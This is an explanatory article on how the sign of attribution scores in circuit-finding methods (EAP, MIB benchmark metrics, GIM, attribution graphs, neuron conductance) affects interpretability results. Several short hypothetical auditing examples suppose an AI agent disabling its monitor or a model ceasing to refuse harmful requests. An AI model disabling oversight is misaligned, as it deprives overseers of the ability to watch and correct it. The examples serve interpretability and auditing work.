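On two of three tasks, EAP was better than an older search method, ACDC, at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Its scores for individual edges were much less accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. For one edge, the predicted rise in the output was large, but corrupting the edge raised the output only slightly. As Syed and colleagues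 gradually moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value, the output responded less and less.

If the response curves more strongly, the score can have the wrong sign. Suppose the output changes by t − 2t² when the activation is a fraction t of the way to its corrupted value. The slope at the start is +1, so EAP gives the edge a score of +1, but fully corrupting the activation changes the output by 1 − 2 = −1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction that also uses the curvature. In this example, the correction adds −2, half the second derivative, which gives the correct value of −1.

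On one GPT-2 task, the corrected scores identified all 20 attention heads with the largest measured effects, and the ordinary scores identified 19. One head ranked 7th by measured effect, 27th by the ordinary score and 12th by the corrected score. But the test ranked heads by magnitude, so it would have counted a score with the right size and the wrong sign as a success. The comparison of attribution with patching in reward models had the same limitation.

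### Heads that work against the right answer

The best-known circuit performs a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads. The circuit includes name mover heads, which raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John", and negative name mover heads, which lower it.

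Syed and colleagues report signed scores for this task as well as their unsigned ranking. A negative score means the edge supports the right answer, because corrupting it lowers the logit difference.

| Edges | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| From name mover heads | −0.091 | 0.285 |
| From negative name mover heads | +0.311 | 0.385 |
| All edges in the circuit | −0.009 | 0.140 |
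| All edges outside the circuit | 0.000 | 0.008 |

On average, name movers and negative name movers have scores with opposite signs, as they should. Without the signs, an edge with the average score for a negative name mover ranks above one with the average score for a name mover, so the top of the list mixes edges that produce the answer with edges that oppose it.

The last two rows show why researchers still rank edges by magnitude. Scores inside the circuit average close to zero because positive and negative edges nearly cancel, but they are spread about 17 times as widely as scores outside it. Only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Magnitude is therefore good for locating the circuit, but understanding what each part does also requires the sign.

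Whether a head promotes or suppresses a behaviour matters most to someone who plans to change the model. Suppose an auditor ranks heads by how much they affect whether an AI agent disables its monitor, then deletes the top one to make the behaviour rarer. If that head suppresses the behaviour, as a negative name mover suppresses "Mary", deleting it would make the agent more likely to disable the monitor.

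### Two measures of a good circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare circuit methods on four models and four kinds of task in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They noticed that some researchers had used "faithfulness" to mean finding the components that help a model do a task, while others meant finding every component with a strong effect, including the harmful ones. The benchmark has a separate measure for each goal.

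Both start from the same ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarize the results in two ways:

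- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better, so CPR favours methods that find helpful components first.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, so a circuit that outperforms the model loses points just as one that falls short does.

To see how the measures differ, suppose a model has four components that add −3, +2, +2 and +2 to the logit difference. The logit difference is 3 with all four intact and 0 with all four ablated. The table shows the effect of adding the components in two different orders, with simple averages in place of the areas.

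| Order | Logit difference with 1, 2, 3 and 4 components | Average f | Average distance of f from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute score first | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Largest signed score first | 2, 4, 6, 3 | 1.25 | 0.42 |

The second order does better on both measures, although it overshoots the model's real behaviour when it has three components. The benchmark's software ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

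Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, object to this use of CMD. A method that correctly gives a harmful component a large negative score will add it to the circuit early, which lowers f and raises the distance. In the example, a method that correctly scored the harmful component at −3 would get a distance of 1.00. A method that wrongly scored it at 0 would add it last and get 0.42, so the less accurate method would get the better result.

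The objection is sound, but much of the problem comes from the order in which the software adds components to a circuit. A circuit that reproduces the whole model has to include the harmful component at some point, but the software adds it before the components that balance it.

### When signs depend on other components

Edin and colleagues developed the GIM method because ordinary gradients can miss components that can substitute for each other. If an attention head gives equal weight to two tokens with the same information, ablating its attention to one of them changes nothing, because the weight shifts to the other. They found this redundancy in every input they examined.

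The same mechanism can reverse a sign. Suppose a head gives two tokens a weight of 0.49 each and a third token 0.02, and each unit of weight on them raises the output by 1, 1.1 and 0. The gradient for the head's attention score on the first token, by a formula that Edin and colleagues derive, is

0.49 × [0.49 × (1 − 1.1) + 0.02 × (1 − 0)] = −0.014

The gradient for the first token is negative because attending more to it takes weight away from the second token, which is slightly more useful. But the first token still supports the output, and reducing attention to both tokens at once would lower the output. GIM flattens the attention weights when calculating the gradient, in this case to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third token then counts for more in the comparison, so the gradient for the first token becomes positive.

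Both signs are correct, one for the effect of changing a single attention score and the other for the effect of changing the redundant scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice depends on the causal question, and that GIM assumes all the interacting scores change.

GIM had an average CPR of 2.13 on the benchmark. The strongest version of EAP that Edin and colleagues tested, which averages gradients along a path as integrated gradients does, scored 1.56. The two methods did about equally well on CMD, where the software ignores the sign. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling positive from negative components. The results fit that explanation, but counting how often each method's signs matched the measured effects would have tested it more directly, and they did not do this.

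Such a count would have to account for differing sign conventions. Edin and colleagues subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, so a positive score means that an edge helps, whereas in Syed and colleagues' formula it means that the edge hurts.

### Selecting edges by sign

A 2025 competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the same benchmark. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the existing edge scores and changed how they chose edges from them. They report that selecting edges by magnitude alone often produces circuits that misrepresent the model's behaviour, because it can take in too many negative edges. Two of their changes concern the sign:

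- **Consistent signs.** They resampled the training examples ten times, computed every edge's score on each sample, and dropped edges whose sign was uncertain. Before this filtering, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores across the samples for GPT-2 on the name task. The figure was 6.5% for the model Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.
- **A fixed share of positive edges.** They filled a set proportion of the circuit with the highest positive scores, then chose the remaining edges by absolute value.

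In the four-component example, a positive share of 60% gives logit differences of 2, 4, 1 and 3. The average distance of f from 1 falls to 0.33, which is better than the average for either order in the table.

The next table gives the validation results for each change on its own. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "science" is a set of school science questions.

| Model and task | CMD, absolute ranking | CMD, fixed positive share | CPR, signed ranking | CPR, consistent signs |
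|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 0.041 | 0.022 | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 0.025 | 0.022 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Gemma-2, names | 0.056 | 0.061 | 5.44 | 5.61 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.148 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.106 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2, science | 0.042 | 0.055 | 1.92 | 1.98 |

Removing edges with inconsistent signs improved CPR in all six cases. The fixed positive share improved CMD in three cases and worsened it in the other three, even though Nikankin and colleagues had tuned the share on the same data. On GPT-2, the fixed share cut CMD almost in half.

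The main results on the public test data combine these changes with an optimization program that searches for the best connected set of edges. The combination beat the baseline in four of six cases on each measure. For CMD, however, the positive share probably contributed little to the improvement. On the validation data, adding it to the optimization program changed the CMD score in only two cases, both with Gemma-2, and in those cases the combination did worse than the baseline on the test data.

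The filter for consistent signs is also more lenient than it looks. It keeps an edge if the interval µ ± 1.96σ/√10 lies entirely on one side of a threshold, where µ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores across ten resamples. That standard deviation already measures the uncertainty of the score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval too narrow. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has an interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. It passes a threshold of zero, although about a quarter of resamples would give it a negative score.

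*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives results on data that the competitors could not see. The entry, which combined all three changes in this test, had a higher CPR than the path-averaging version of EAP in seven of nine cases. On CMD it was better in three cases, equal in three and worse in three. One of the losses was large, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14 for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions. The sign filter may be responsible, since on its own it had more than doubled the CMD of Qwen-2.5 on the same task. An edge whose effect changes from one question to the next can still be part of how the model works, so removing it may take away behaviour that the circuit needs.

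### Circuit scores based on KL divergence

Some researchers score edges by how much ablating them changes the whole output distribution, measured by KL divergence. As in the earlier example with Rome and Paris, this measures the size of the change but not which answer became more likely. Basic EAP can't use this metric because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient there is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Versions that average gradients along a path avoid this problem because most of the path lies away from the clean run.

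*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) points out that a KL-based score penalizes every shift in probability equally and so loses the direction. Such a score can also lead a path-averaging method to omit components with an important negative effect. The paper's method looks for directions that the gradients of differently worded prompts share, and scores each component by its squared share of those directions. The ten heads it ranked highest on the name task all belonged to the 26-head circuit, but a squared share is never negative, so it cannot show which heads promote "Mary" and which suppress it.

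A KL-based score should never be negative, but rounding errors can make it negative. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compares edge scores from a popular circuit library with more precise calculations. The divergence is a sum of positive and negative terms that nearly cancel when an edge hardly matters, so a small rounding error can exceed the true value. At the default precision, between 19% and 59% of the scores in three GPT-2 tests were negative or wrong by more than 10%, and thousands were negative. A user could easily mistake a negative score for evidence that an edge works against the behaviour.

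### Negative edges in Anthropic's attribution graphs

Later work builds circuits from parts smaller than whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a method that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks from features that are mostly inactive, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they graph how the active features affect each other and the output. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation multiplied by a connection weight, and it can be negative. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for basketball have positive edges to the word "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

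A complete graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, and this step ignores the sign:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide each edge by the total for its target, so that the edges entering each feature add up to 1.
3. Add up the influence of each feature on the output along all direct and indirect paths.
4. Keep the features that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

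Suppose three edges with weights of +6, −5 and +1 enter a feature. Their sum is 2, but pruning uses their absolute values, which give them shares of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08. The inhibiting edge therefore counts almost as much as the +6 edge. This is right for pruning because discarding negative edges would make the feature's input appear to be 7 instead of 2.

The influence score is harder to interpret. A feature might raise the output by 3 along one path and lower it by 3 along another. Its net effect is zero, but both paths increase its influence score. To learn what the feature does, a researcher has to follow the signed edges that remain after pruning.

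Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence scores by ablating features and measuring how much other features changed. The rank correlation was 0.72, but they used the absolute size of each change because the influence is unsigned, so this test doesn't measure direction. They tested direction in their case studies by reversing groups of features and checking whether later features and the output moved the way the graph predicted. The results were generally consistent with the graphs. The experimental setup nearly guarantees the effect on the very next feature in a chain, so the informative effects are those further along.

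Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution graphs handle inhibition poorly. The graphs show only active features, but a model's behaviour can depend on a feature that another has switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed those features, but the graph omits them by default. The researchers found them by pairing prompts about known people, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as an invented Michael Batkin, and examining the features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

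Averaging over many prompts does not solve this. To remove connections that never matter in practice, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each connection weight V between features i and j by a measure of how often the two are active together:

V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and E is the average over a large collection of text. If feature i inhibits feature j so strongly that they are never active together, E[aᵢaⱼ] is zero, and a connection weight of −10 becomes 0. This calculation is therefore more likely to hide inhibition when one feature suppresses the other more completely.

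An auditor could run into this problem when studying why a model stopped refusing harmful requests. If a new feature suppressed the model's refusal features, the graph for a harmful request might show neither the refusal features nor the negative edges into them. A better way to find the cause would be to compare that graph with one for a similar request that the model still refuses.

### The sign of a neuron's activation

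Neurons are the smallest natural parts of a language model, and their activations can be negative. Each neuron in an MLP block has a fixed output vector, and the block adds up these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

m = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

A negative activation adds a negative multiple of the neuron's output vector. Suppose a neuron in the last layer of a reward model has an output vector that raises the reward by 2 for each unit of activation. Activations of 3 and −3 then change the reward by +6 and −6, respectively. The same neuron can thus raise or lower the reward, unlike a sparse autoencoder feature.

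How much the sign of a neuron's activation matters depends on the model's design. In GPT-2, an activation cannot fall below about −0.17, so negative activations are always small. In Llama models, each activation is the product of two numbers, and it can be strongly negative if the second number is. The sign is also partly a convention in these models, because reversing the signs of both the second number and the neuron's output vector reverses the sign of every activation of that neuron without changing the network's behaviour. Interpreting a negative activation therefore requires checking what the output vector does.

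Ignoring the sign of a neuron's activations can make the neuron seem more confusing than it is. Suppose a neuron has large positive activations on French text and large negative ones on legal contracts. Sorting texts by absolute activation would mix the two groups, so the neuron would appear to respond to unrelated things at random. Sorting by signed activation would put the groups at opposite ends of the list.

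*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, disputes the standard view that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if positive and negative activations are treated separately. A neuron could therefore have one job for positive activations and another for negative ones. The estimate concerns how understandable neurons are. To learn whether a neuron raises or lowers a reward, an auditor would still have to combine its activation with the effect of its output vector.

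Even that combination can be misleading about how a change in the input affected the output. In *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan discuss how scores for hidden neurons can have the wrong sign, and propose a measure called conductance. Conductance follows the path from baseline to input, as integrated gradients does, and at each step multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the neuron by the change in the neuron's activation.

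Suppose a neuron's activation is y = 3 − x and the output is 2y. As x rises from a baseline of 0 to 2, the activation falls from 3 to 1 and the output falls from 6 to 2.

| Score for the neuron | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 − 2 | +1 |
| Gradient × activation | 2 × 1 | +2 |
| Conductance | 2 × (1 − 3) | −4 |

The first two scores suggest that the neuron raised the output, but the input lowered the output by 4, entirely through this neuron. The +2 correctly measures a different effect, since setting the neuron to zero would lower the output by 2. If x measured how far an answer goes in disabling a monitor and the output were the reward, an auditor relying on either of the first two scores could mistake a penalty for a bonus.
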